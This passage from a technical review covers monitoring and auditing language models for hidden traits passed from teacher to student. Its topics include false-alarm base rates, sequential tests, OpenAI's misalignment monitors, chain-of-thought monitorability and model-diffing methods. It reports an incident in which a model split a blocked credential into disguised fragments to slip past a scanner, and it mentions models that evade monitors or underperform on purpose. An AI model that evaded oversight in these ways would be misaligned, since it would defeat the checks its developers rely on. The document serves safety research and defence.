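If every alarm needs a behavioural test, someone has to run the test and act on the result. Developers would prefer a monitor that runs unattended and alerts them only when a student is acquiring a harmful trait. What counts as "real time" depends on what the monitor checks. If it checks training data, it must judge each batch before the student trains on it. If it checks a training run, it must measure the student every few steps, but a slightly late alarm is tolerable because the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. If it checks a deployed model, it must examine outputs and written reasoning before an action takes effect, which may leave only seconds.

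In reinforcement learning, there is no finished dataset to examine before training. The student generates its training text during the run, and a judge's preferences can reach it through the rewards.

### When few checkpoints are dangerous

How far an operator can trust an alarm depends on how common danger is, as well as on the monitor's error rates. If a share π of checkpoints is dangerous, the share of alarms that are correct is

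π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR]

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The seven-trait monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 4.4% for the second figure. The table applies the formula to these values, keeping the miss rate at 1.8%.

| Dangerous checkpoints | Correct alarms if FPR is 0.4% | Correct alarms if FPR is 2.0% | Correct alarms if FPR is 4.4% |
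|---|---|---|---|
| 46%, as in the test | over 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 1% | 71% | 33% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 5% | 2% |

The same monitor could therefore raise mostly false alarms at a company where most runs are harmless, even if its alarms were almost always correct in the published test. If 0.1% of checkpoints are dangerous, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.011%, or one in 9,000, for nine in ten alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate is this low, an evaluator would need to test about 27,000 independent safe checkpoints without a false alarm, and the published test had 251.

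A second test can make up for much of this. Suppose the operator follows each alarm with a test that catches 95% of dangerous checkpoints and flags 5% of safe ones. If both tests raise an alarm, the chance that the checkpoint is dangerous rises from 33% to 90% when 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, and from 5% to 48% when 0.1% are. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. A second monitor that uses the same activations would probably repeat many of the first one's errors, so a test of the student's answers is a better choice.

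### Checking the same run many times

Each run in the published test had 13 checkpoints. If a monitor has a 2% chance of a false alarm at each one and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run is

1 − 0.98¹³ = 23%

A developer who carried out 1,000 runs, ten of them dangerous, would get false alarms in about 229 of the 990 harmless ones. Even if the monitor caught all ten dangerous runs, only 4% of the runs it flagged would be dangerous. Limiting false alarms to 5% of harmless runs would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% per check, and the monitor would miss more dangerous checkpoints at that stricter threshold.

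Checks on the same run are rarely independent, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights. In an invented example, a tenth of harmless runs have a 20% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint, and the rest never raise one. The average false-alarm rate is still 2% per check, but only 9.5% of harmless runs now raise a false alarm. If the errors were perfectly correlated within each run, 2% of harmless runs would raise one.

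The trait-space monitor's false alarms appear to cluster somewhat by run. All five came from runs that later became dangerous, and none came from the 156 checkpoints of the number-list runs. If each checkpoint had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of seeing none at those 156 would have been about 4%. But the 12 number-list runs used one dataset and only four models. Even if the runs were independent, seeing no false alarms in 12 runs would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 22% per run.

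Correlated errors also make it less useful to wait for a second alarm before acting. If errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the false positive rate from about 2% to 0.04% per pair. If an error persists from one checkpoint to the next, the rate stays near 2% and waiting only delays the response. Misses can also persist, so checking more often would probably not have helped the uncalibrated monitor on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it missed every dangerous checkpoint.

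Monitors of deployed models can make far more checks than this. If a classifier checks every token and has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm on each, it will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of million-token sessions.

### How many items a decision takes

For a stream of data, the operator has to balance speed against error. The standard method is the sequential likelihood-ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It fixes two acceptable error rates in advance: α, the chance of flagging a clean stream, and β, the chance of clearing a biased one. It then works as follows:

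1. Start a total at zero and add the log-likelihood ratio of each new item.
2. Raise an alarm if the total reaches log((1 − β)/α).
3. Declare the stream clean if the total falls to log(β/(1 − α)).
4. Otherwise, read another item.

With both error rates at 1%, the limits are 4.6 nats above and below zero. These limits account for repeated checking, so the operator can check the total after every item without increasing the error rates.

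The likelihood test PHLE had an AUROC of 0.62 on one number list when it compared owl-loving and train-loving teachers. In the normal model used earlier, this is a separation of d = 0.43 standard deviations, so each item from the suspected source adds d²/2, or 0.093 nats, on average. The expected number of items before a decision is then about

[(1 − β) log((1 − β)/α) + β log(β/(1 − α))] / (d²/2) = 4.50 / 0.093 ≈ 48

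A test that fixed the number of items in advance would need 116 for the same error rates. The harder comparison, between an owl-loving teacher and one with no prompt, had an AUROC of 0.54, which raises the number of items the sequential test needs to about 450.

These figures leave out the small amount by which the last item carries the total past a limit. They also depend on three assumptions: every item comes from the same source, the scores are independent, and each score is a true log-likelihood ratio. The third is the least safe. With PHLE's typical calibration slope of about 0.3, an operator who stopped at an uncorrected total of 4.6 nats would have only about 1.4 nats of real evidence, and an intended error rate of 1% would become about 20%.

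Mixed data slows the test much more. If only a tenth of the items carry the trait, the test needs roughly 4,800 items to reach a decision, the same hundredfold increase as in a test of fixed length. In an experiment with 10,000 number lists, the student would have trained on nearly half of them by then.

The operator must also design the test for a mixture of clean and biased items. In a test designed for a pure stream, each clean item counts as evidence against the trait. With nine clean items for every biased one, the total falls by an average of 0.075 nats per item. The test would classify this stream as clean about 97% of the time, after roughly 60 items. An operator who doesn't know the proportion would have to run several versions of the test at once.

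A stream can also start clean and change later, for example when a supplier replaces its model. A test that has already declared the stream clean is no use then. The usual solution is a cumulative sum that never falls below zero:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + Λₖ)

Here Λₖ is the log-likelihood ratio of item k, and the monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. In a clean stream, false alarms are at least eʰ items apart on average. Allowing one false alarm per million items requires h = 13.8, so the monitor would detect a complete change of source after about 150 items. If only a tenth of the new items carried the trait, detection would take about 15,000 items.

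### When the calibration no longer fits

An unattended monitor can fail without visible signs when a new model, full fine-tuning or a longer run makes its calibration outdated, as happened with the trait-space monitor.

The detector that works best on familiar models can be the wrong choice for a new one. Linear regression was weaker than the random forest on the four original models, but on the larger Qwen model it missed only 34.5% of dangerous checkpoints, while the uncalibrated random forest missed all of them. An operator would learn that the ranking had reversed only by testing the new model's behaviour.

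Testing behaviour at every checkpoint would remove most of the reason for having a monitor. A run with 13 checkpoints would require 936 written answers and 1,872 calls to a judge. Testing a random sample of unflagged checkpoints requires fewer answers per run but takes a long time to reveal that the monitor has failed. If the monitor has stopped working and 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, the operator must test about 300 checkpoints, which takes more than 21,000 answers, for a 95% chance of finding a dangerous one. If 0.1% are dangerous, the operator must test about 3,000 checkpoints.

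Testing the alarm on planted cases takes fewer resources. A developer can train the current model on a dataset known to cause the problem and check whether the alarm sounds. This test should be run whenever the model or training method changes, but it covers only the kinds of trait the developer has thought to plant.

### Traits outside the chosen directions

A monitor that projects activations onto fixed directions measures only the part of a change that lies along them. Each activation in the Llama model that Nghiem and colleagues used has 4,096 values, which the monitor reduces to seven, one for each direction. If a new trait shifted the activations in a random direction, the monitor would capture on average 7/4,096 of the shift's squared length, or about 4% of its length.

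Real traits do not lie in random directions. A tendency to deceive users would probably overlap with the directions for honesty and harmlessness, so the monitor might detect it without a direction for deception. There is much less reason to expect such overlap for a preference for one politician. The monitor's good results on emergent misalignment are therefore little evidence that it would detect such preferences.

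The operator could instead derive the directions from the data. Nghiem and colleagues tried the seven main directions in which activations had shifted during the calibration runs, and the best version missed 18.0% of dangerous checkpoints while flagging 2.0% of safe ones. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, and it missed at least 31.8%. These methods don't require a list of traits, but a regressor still had to learn from labelled runs which shifts were dangerous, and an unfamiliar trait would have no such labels.

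The main difficulty is monitoring for unknown traits, because nobody can write a description of a trait they have not imagined. Monitoring for many known traits is a smaller problem. To test a pure stream for 100 traits, each as detectable as the one in the PHLE example, an operator could divide the 1% false alarm rate equally among them. The upper limit would rise from 4.6 to 9.2 nats, and detecting a trait that was present would take about 97 items instead of 48. The amount of computation would still grow with every trait added.

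### What OpenAI monitors

AI companies run continuous monitors on their own models, and OpenAI has published the most relevant account. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system introduced in August. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token the model writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists four layers that come before people respond: activation probes, a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation.

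Running a test that needs little computing power on everything, and a more demanding one on the few cases it flags, is a sensible answer to the base-rate problem, but it still takes a lot of computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, though this varied widely between workloads. It required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as its Sol model. By October, it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, a later and stronger model than Sol.

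These systems are designed to detect misbehaviour, such as unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards, not trait transfer. If a student acquired a willingness to break rules, the system might catch it when the student broke one, but without identifying the teacher or dataset responsible. A student that had come to favour one country's interests might break no rules and so go undetected. The published results on the trait-space monitor don't fill this gap, because they cover only supervised fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning produces the same pattern of activations.

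Judging a whole sequence of actions matters, as does testing a whole dataset, because the parts can look harmless separately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a scanner that blocked a model from using an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the complete text never reached the scanner. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the session as it develops and can pause it.

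OpenAI tested that monitor by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. But the tasks came from incidents OpenAI had already noticed, so the replay could not show how many unfamiliar problems the monitor would miss. Separately, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported several weaknesses in the company's monitoring as of July.

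### Who responds to an alarm

Someone must have the authority to stop a run and enough information to decide whether to stop it. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding a problem. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

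The two stages can take a total of an hour, slightly longer than an entire training run in the number experiments by Nief and colleagues. Most of the delay comes from finding the problem and deciding what it means, since stopping the computers is quick. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

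Pausing when in doubt suits a suspected break-in, because the teams can usually check which commands the model ran and which systems it reached. A hidden trait leaves no comparable record. To confirm an alarm about one, the teams would have to question the student and compare it with control students, which could take many hours if the controls did not already exist. They could rarely rule out a false alarm in 30 minutes, so under the rule they would pause almost every flagged run. If 1% of checkpoints were dangerous and the monitor had the same error rates as Nghiem's, about two thirds of the alarms would be false.

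For deployed agents, OpenAI allows more room for judgement. Its monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often. This arrangement depends on the user recognising the problem. An attempt to bypass a restriction would be easier to recognise than a slight, consistent bias spread over thousands of answers.

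When an alarm goes off during training, a developer can save the current checkpoint, withhold it from release, and test it without pausing the run. This makes false alarms less disruptive, provided that nobody uses the suspect model to write training data in the meantime.

### Models that write down less of their reasoning

Monitors of deployed models often read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. When that reasoning is informative, a monitor may detect a harmful plan before the model carries it out. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute report that many of the properties this detection depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

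One of those properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. The institute measured this need by having models solve mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. The times are estimates of difficulty. The test measures what a model can do without written reasoning, not how often it omits reasoning in ordinary use.

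OpenAI similarly reports a substantial decrease in how well GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought can be monitored, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour may well explain the lower count, but if the flags relied partly on written reasoning, some of the fall could come from reasoning that the monitor could no longer read. The count alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

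Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Their two indirect measures were how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to model design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers consider both measures imperfect but expect that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

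The finding about model-generated data is relevant to any student trained on a teacher's output, because such training could pass on a trait and also make the student's reasoning less reliable for detecting it. The study did not test whether these effects occur together.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitoring in three test models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, including one trained to evade a monitor. Because the reward does not come from a monitor, the model is not taught to satisfy one. This also avoids a risk specific to trait transfer, that a monitor could pass on its own preferences through the rewards it gives.

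More informative reasoning would be most useful for detecting traits that affect a model's plans. A student model that has picked up a preference for owls from number lists may answer "owl" with no intermediate step to write down. Reading its reasoning would then reveal little more than reading only the answer.

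## Examining the trained student

An auditor can examine the trained student's weights and activations as well as its answers. If the base model is also available, the auditor can subtract its weights or activations from the student's to isolate what fine-tuning changed. Searching the student is easier in one respect than searching the training data, because training combines thousands of small effects that are hard to see in the data.

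The comparison depends on the reference model. If the base model already had the trait, the subtraction cancels it and the student appears not to have it.

### Comparing the student with its base model

Researchers call this approach model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a simple version, the Activation Difference Lens:

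1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the base model's middle-layer activation from the student's, and average over the passages: δ̄ = average of (h_student − h_base).
3. Read the result as words. The logit lens multiplies δ̄ by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it favours. Patchscope instead inserts δ̄ into a prompt made of repeated words, so that the model names whatever the vector represents.
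4. Amplify it. Add a multiple of δ̄ to the student's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests, at the highest strength that leaves the answers coherent.

Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 narrowly trained models. Most had learned false facts, harmful advice or a secret word, and one was a Qwen student that had learned a preference for cats from number lists. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the two models. It identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the results gave a correct detailed description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

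For the cat-loving student, Patchscope's ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although an arrow from the prompt's format received 95% of the probability. When the difference was amplified, the response to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist included a line about cat coffee. The agent identified the preference without prompting either model. This is good evidence that a trait learned from numbers can leave a readable trace, but it comes from one student, which Minder and colleagues chose because no other open model of this kind showed a reliable preference.

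They suspect the trace is a form of overfitting. If all the training examples have something in common, the student can lower its loss by always representing it, even on unrelated text. To test this on models trained on false facts, they replaced the part of the student's activation along δ̄ with the base model's. The students then predicted their training data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

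The explanation also predicts when the trace will be weak. When Minder and colleagues mixed the false-fact documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, their agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the mark for naming the general subject without any of the specific false facts. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the trace faded much faster than the false belief. Broad training, such as turning a base model into a chat model, left little or no trace. A student trained only on number lists is therefore an easy case for detection, and a developer who mixes a teacher's output with other data may produce a student that has the trait without the trace. Nobody has yet run the mixing test on a student with a hidden trait.

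### Readable and unreadable students

Even narrow training does not always leave a readable trace. Hadley and Gultepe measured the average change that fine-tuning made to the activations of their Gemma and Llama students on 512 ordinary number lists, then looked up which tokens that change favoured. The trace was clear when a steering vector had given the teacher its preference. The top tokens were variants of "Cats" for one Gemma student and "Dog" for another, and the change matched the teacher's vector most closely at the layer where the experimenters had added it.

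When the teacher's preference came from a prompt, the tokens were mostly meaningless. The dog-loving teacher's Gemma student gave "loneliness" and "infants", and the Llama students gave "Question" and fragments of punctuation. The cat-loving teacher's Gemma student gave "adorable" and "foxes", which could lead an auditor to suspect the wrong animal. Weak transfer does not explain the uninformative tokens, because the Llama students of prompted teachers named the right animal almost every time.

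Hadley and Gultepe argue that a prompt changes the teacher's activations at every layer, and that a single vector need not reproduce all of those changes. Blank and colleagues did find such a vector in students of prompted teachers. They also found it with code and paraphrases, and when the teacher had acquired its preference by fine-tuning. Their main model was Qwen, as was the cat-loving student that Minder and colleagues interpreted successfully, so Qwen students may be easier to interpret. The methods also differ. Minder and colleagues used the opening tokens of web text and found Patchscope more informative than the output matrix, which Hadley and Gultepe used. An auditor should try both, but should not clear a student because neither turns up telling words.

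Researchers can also find a trace of a trait without learning much about the attitude behind it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a method that learns a shared dictionary of features for the base model and the student, then looks for features that fine-tuning changed. In a student with a preference for cats, the method isolated a relevant direction. Subtracting that direction made the student reply that it had no favourite animal. Adding it to the base model produced more talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, but no clear preference for cats. The direction seems to produce the preference only in combination with other changes in the student.

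### STIFLE: what several updates have in common

An auditor who can obtain several datasets from the same teacher can also use STIFLE, which Egan and colleagues developed, to look for a trait in the weights without naming it first. The method relies on the assumption that a teacher's disposition pushes every student in much the same way, whatever the task, whereas tasks such as mathematics and news summaries call for different skills.

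The auditor fine-tunes the same base model separately on each of m datasets and records the weight changes Δ₁ to Δₘ. Their average is Δ̄, and their spread is the scatter matrix

S = (1/m) Σ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ

The estimated trait direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

An example with two directions shows what S⁻¹ does. Let the trait's coefficient average 1 across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let a capability's coefficient average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The average update points mainly at the capability, by five to one. If the two vary independently and lie at right angles, applying S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance:

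trait: 1 / 0.1² = 100

capability: 5 / 2² = 1.25

The estimate now points at the trait by 80 to one.

Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with nine animal preferences and ten tasks, made up of numbers, code and the eight tasks in their own collection. For each task, they computed û from the other nine and then edited the weights of the student trained on the tenth:

θ(α) = θ_base + Δ − α(Δ · û)û

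At α = 0 the student is unchanged, and at α = 1 it has lost everything it learned along û. As α rose towards 1, the students named the teacher's animal less often. For each task, some value in this range removed the preference while task performance stayed about the same. Egan and colleagues measured performance by adherence to the requested format for lists, accuracy on held-out questions for reasoning tasks, and word overlap with a reference for summaries. They did not measure the effect on coding ability.

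Removal does little harm in these experiments, but a developer still has to choose α. Egan and colleagues recommend the smallest value at which a behavioural test no longer detects the trait, so the developer must identify the trait first.

At larger values of α, between about 1 and 5, the animal preference came back and task performance dropped sharply. Between about 5 and 8, the model stopped giving one-word answers and began to mention the animal even when the question was about something else, such as the capital of France. An auditor could therefore read the replies to ordinary questions and notice that one animal keeps appearing. Above about 8, the model wrote incoherent text.

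Egan and colleagues call this amplification, but it also reverses the direction of the update along û. The component along û is multiplied by (1 − α), so at α = 7 it is six times as large and points the opposite way. The student still named the animal, both as its favourite and as its least favourite, so the test reveals the subject of the trait more reliably than the student's attitude towards it. This hardly matters for an animal, but an auditor who saw a politician's name would still need to find out whether the student favoured or opposed that politician. Negative values of α, which strengthen the update in its original direction, might help, but the published tests cover only values from 0 to 10.

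### Where STIFLE's assumptions can fail

As Egan and colleagues point out, STIFLE returns a direction whether or not there is a trait to find. Nine weight updates cannot span a space of about 20 million dimensions, so S has no ordinary inverse, and the method adds a small constant to make it invertible. As that constant shrinks, û approaches a direction along which all nine updates have exactly the same coefficient. Almost any nine vectors in so large a space, even random ones, have such a direction, so perfect consistency across the datasets used to compute û is not evidence of a trait. The evidence is that the tenth student, which was not used in the calculation, still lost its preference.

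An auditor needs the same kind of check, and also a control that uses datasets written by a neutral teacher for the same tasks. STIFLE would return a direction for those datasets too, and amplifying it would show what the method finds when there is no hidden trait. Egan and colleagues do not report such a control.

Their teacher also made the trait unusually easy to isolate. It was the base model with a prompt added, so a love of one animal was almost the only difference between the two. A real teacher differs from the student's base model in many ways, and some of them, such as its tone or its habit of hedging, would appear in every dataset. Suppose one such harmless habit had an average coefficient of 2 and the same standard deviation of 0.1 as the trait in the example. Its weight would be 200, twice the trait's, so the estimate would be a mixture dominated by the habit.

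The datasets must come from one teacher and be varied. If they all exercise the same skill to the same degree, that skill looks as consistent as a trait. Datasets from several teachers with different traits have no common trait to recover. An auditor who receives only a finished student has a single update, so they cannot use the method without access to the teacher or more of its output.

For STIFLE to find a trait, the trait must also pass to the students consistently. Egan and colleagues see little danger in this requirement, because a trait that transfers erratically will not show up reliably in the student either. That holds for a student trained on all the datasets, but a developer may train on only one. If a trait has a coefficient of 1 in one of nine datasets and zero in the rest, its average is 0.11 and its variance 0.099, so its weight is about 1.1, slightly less than the capability's.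 STIFLE would miss it, although the student trained on that one dataset might show the trait strongly. Such a case is plausible, because transfer varied about this much between animals in their own news summaries.

Finally, the trait must not help with the tasks. A love of owls doesn't help with arithmetic, but a tendency to exploit how tasks are graded might help with coding and not with summarising. Its coefficient would then rise and fall with coding skill. Egan and colleagues consider such cases unlikely for the traits known to pass this way, and suggest using many different tasks to make them rarer.

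### Amplifying a trait for an automated audit

With only one student and its base model, an auditor can still amplify the difference between their outputs. A model computes a score, or logit, for every token before it turns the scores into probabilities. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an earlier technique that exaggerates the difference between the two sets of logits as the model writes:

z = z_student + α(z_student − z_base)

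This makes rare behaviours appear more often. It amplifies every change alike, though, including the harmless ones.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) try to amplify the trait more than the other changes from fine-tuning. They freeze the base model and give it a short trainable prefix, a block of internal vectors that every layer treats as if it came from earlier text. They train the prefix on 5,000 everyday requests to make the base model's next-token probabilities match the student's as closely as possible. A prefix the length of 16 tokens is too small to reproduce everything that fine-tuning changed. If the trait shifts the probabilities in the same way on most prompts, the prefix should learn that shift first and leave out the scattered changes that keep the trait hidden.

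The researchers tested the method on students that preferred owls or the soft drink Fanta. The students had learned from a prompted teacher's next-token probabilities on unrelated text. The researchers picked checkpoints that expressed the preference only when asked. Petri, the automated auditing program, then questioned each model in 30 separate sessions without being told the subject. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which Petri identified the preference.

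| Model and preference | Student itself | Base model with prefix | Base model with LoRA | Fully trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, owl | 37 | 70 | 10 | 17 |
| Llama, Fanta | 33 | 100 | 47 | 47 |
| Qwen, owl | 12 | 40 | 7 | 23 |
| Qwen, Fanta | 8 | 47 | 7 | 3 |

All the copies learned the preference about equally well. The larger ones also seem to have learned when not to express it, which is why they were no easier to audit. The AuditBench agent also improved, from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta in Llama.

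In one test, Talaei and colleagues trained a student that preferred owls further on mathematics, using reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose by ten percentage points, and its preference for owls hardly changed. With a prefix, Petri still found the preference in 28 of 30 sessions. This result is encouraging because most tests examine the student straight after it learns the trait.

The method may have worked partly because of how the students acquired their preference. The prefix imitates the internal vectors through which a prompt acts on a model, and Talaei and colleagues think this is why the prefix beat LoRA. They expect weaker results for traits that came from poisoned data or direct edits to the weights. They also gave Petri instructions for finding preferences, since its usual scenarios are designed to find harmful behaviour.

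The best prefix length depends on the trait, so the suggested method is to try five lengths and keep the highest detection rate. Taking the best of five results makes a false alarm more likely, so an auditor should put a clean student through the same five trials before deciding what rate is suspicious.

### Asking a model to describe the change

Auditors can also train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its behaviour has changed. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced this approach, using a LoRA adapter, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended it to larger models and more varied behaviours in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, and trained one adapter to make every copy describe its own. An auditor can then attach that adapter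 to a new model with the same base and ask the model whether it has any unusual habits.

On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 44% for the best tool that works on activations. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool of any kind, but Sheshadri and colleagues measured 58% for raw text completion with a helper model. The lead over methods that need only the model's text may therefore be small. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their planted behaviour at least once.

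None of those models learned its behaviour from unrelated data. The closest test used nine models that had learned, from encrypted text, to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Much of that training data would have looked like gibberish to a reader. The adapter's answers led to the right conclusion in 57.8% of attempts. They revealed that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but none of the answers mentioned the cipher. This result may not carry over to hidden traits, because encrypted text has a meaning that the model learns to decode, while number lists have none.

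The main weakness is that a model with none of the behaviours the adapter learned to report tends to claim one of them anyway. Shenoy and colleagues looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests. Two models that did so admitted something of the kind in 33.0% of answers, but similar models that did not still made the admission in 15.8%. A single confession is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor should compare the student's confession rate with that of control students.

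Their adapter also worked less well on behaviours that were present before its training began. It reported two such behaviours in 8–10% of answers, compared with 22–26% when the researchers added the same behaviours afterwards. As with model diffing, a trait already in the base model is harder to find.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, study unplanned changes. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public repository, measured how each one's compliance with harmful requests differed from its base model's, and trained adapters to describe the difference. Their own adapter design, which receives the base model's output and the fine-tuning update as separate inputs, generally did better than an ordinary adapter, including on unfamiliar models. Unplanned changes are closer to hidden trait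 transfer, because the training data need not have anything to do with them. But the adapter learned to report on 13 safety categories, none of which would cover a preference for a politician.

A separate model can describe the student instead. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. These oracles could recover information that a model had learned in fine-tuning, even when the text it was processing did not contain that information. They could do this without having trained on any fine-tuned model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on the suspect model's activations can leave the oracle unable to detect particular concepts.

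An oracle's descriptions are noisy, so how an evaluator scores them matters. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested how often a judge finds an interest that the model was not given. The researchers gave an oracle the activation differences of models with planted interests, such as baking or military submarines, and had a judge look for the wrong interest in each description. The judge found it in up to 6.4% of cases at one layer and in none at a later layer. Nearly all the false matches came from one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. An auditor can run the same check by searching descriptions of a dog-loving student for an interest in cats. The paper's main finding also calls for caution, since the way researchers train such models strongly affects how easily they can interpret them.

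### What counts as confirmation

The tools in this section can only suggest that a student has a hidden trait. To confirm it, an auditor first has to show that the trait affects the student's behaviour, by asking the student new questions about the trait and comparing its answers with those of control students. A word produced by Patchscope or a self-report obtained with an adapter is not enough, because a student can represent something that never affects what it does.

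A second kind of evidence comes from intervening on the direction the tool found. If it carries the trait, removing it from the student should weaken the behaviour, and adding it to the base model should produce the behaviour. Blank and colleagues did both. To remove the direction, they replaced the student's component along it with the base model's, since setting the component to zero could have disrupted the student for unrelated reasons. The auditor should repeat the intervention with other directions to check that the effect is specific. Minder and colleagues warn that random vectors make too easy a comparison, because a model may barely respond to them. They instead used the difference between the base model's activations at two random points in ordinary text.

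A successful intervention is strong evidence that the direction matters, but the student may still have the trait if the intervention fails. Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students had strong preferences that no single vector could account for, so for such students the evidence has to come from the behavioural comparison alone.

Neither kind of evidence identifies where the trait came from, since the student could have picked it up from another dataset in the mixture. Retraining without the suspect data would be the most direct test, but a developer may not be able to afford it. Running SALVE on the dataset costs less and provides separate evidence, because its search uses the data and the base model, not the finished student. If SALVE and the evidence from the student both point to cats, coincidence is unlikely.

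The auditor must also test the version of the model that people will use, because developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization). Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, trained two Qwen students on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas, then compressed the students from 16 bits per weight to 4 using two common methods. The table shows the average probability of answering "panda".

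| Version | Students | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 54% | 17% |
| 4 bits, HQQ method | 64% | 17% |
| 4 bits, NF4 method | 29% | 18% |

The two methods introduced rounding errors of almost the same size that differed only in their arrangement. Both methods preserved more than 99% of what fine-tuning had changed in the weights. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors among neighbouring weights, the gap between students and controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original size. Students that had learned the preference from text about pandas hardly changed under either method.

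The experiment covers one animal, one model and two training seeds, but it matters directly for audits. An examination of the weights would find nearly the same change in both compressed versions, although one shows the preference about four times as strongly as the other. Compression also affects how many questions the auditor needs to ask. By the sample-size formula given earlier, distinguishing the 16-bit students from the controls would take about 22 independent answers from each model, while the NF4 version would take about 250. An auditor who planned the test on the original model could easily approve the compressed one, and a later change of compression method could bring the preference back.

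## Choosing a test by where the trait is carried

The compressed panda students show that a test can measure one part of a model accurately and give a false picture of the model's behaviour. Madl argues in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that a test is reliable only if it measures the trait's carrier, the part of the model through which the trait reaches the student. An auditor who measures a different part can get a clean result from a student that has the trait.

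Madl defines a carrier by experiment. A component carries a trait if removing, replacing or neutralising it stops the trait from passing, while the student still learns whatever the training openly teaches. A component can carry a trait without storing it. For example, a model's output matrix, which turns its final activation into a score for every token, can carry a trait even if training changed only the earlier layers, which Madl calls the body, because the change has to pass through that matrix to affect the model's words. Madl found that the carrier differed between a small image classifier, preferences for a single word, and flattery.

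### What a screen needs to do

Screens aim to predict transfer before the student is trained, and their usefulness depends on whether they are predictive, mechanistic or deployable. A screen is predictive if its scores rise with the amount of transfer in the cases tested. It is mechanistic if changing the quantity it measures changes the amount of transfer. It is deployable if a fixed threshold gives a known false negative rate, even for an unfamiliar trait or model. Madl argues that only a mechanistic screen can be deployable.

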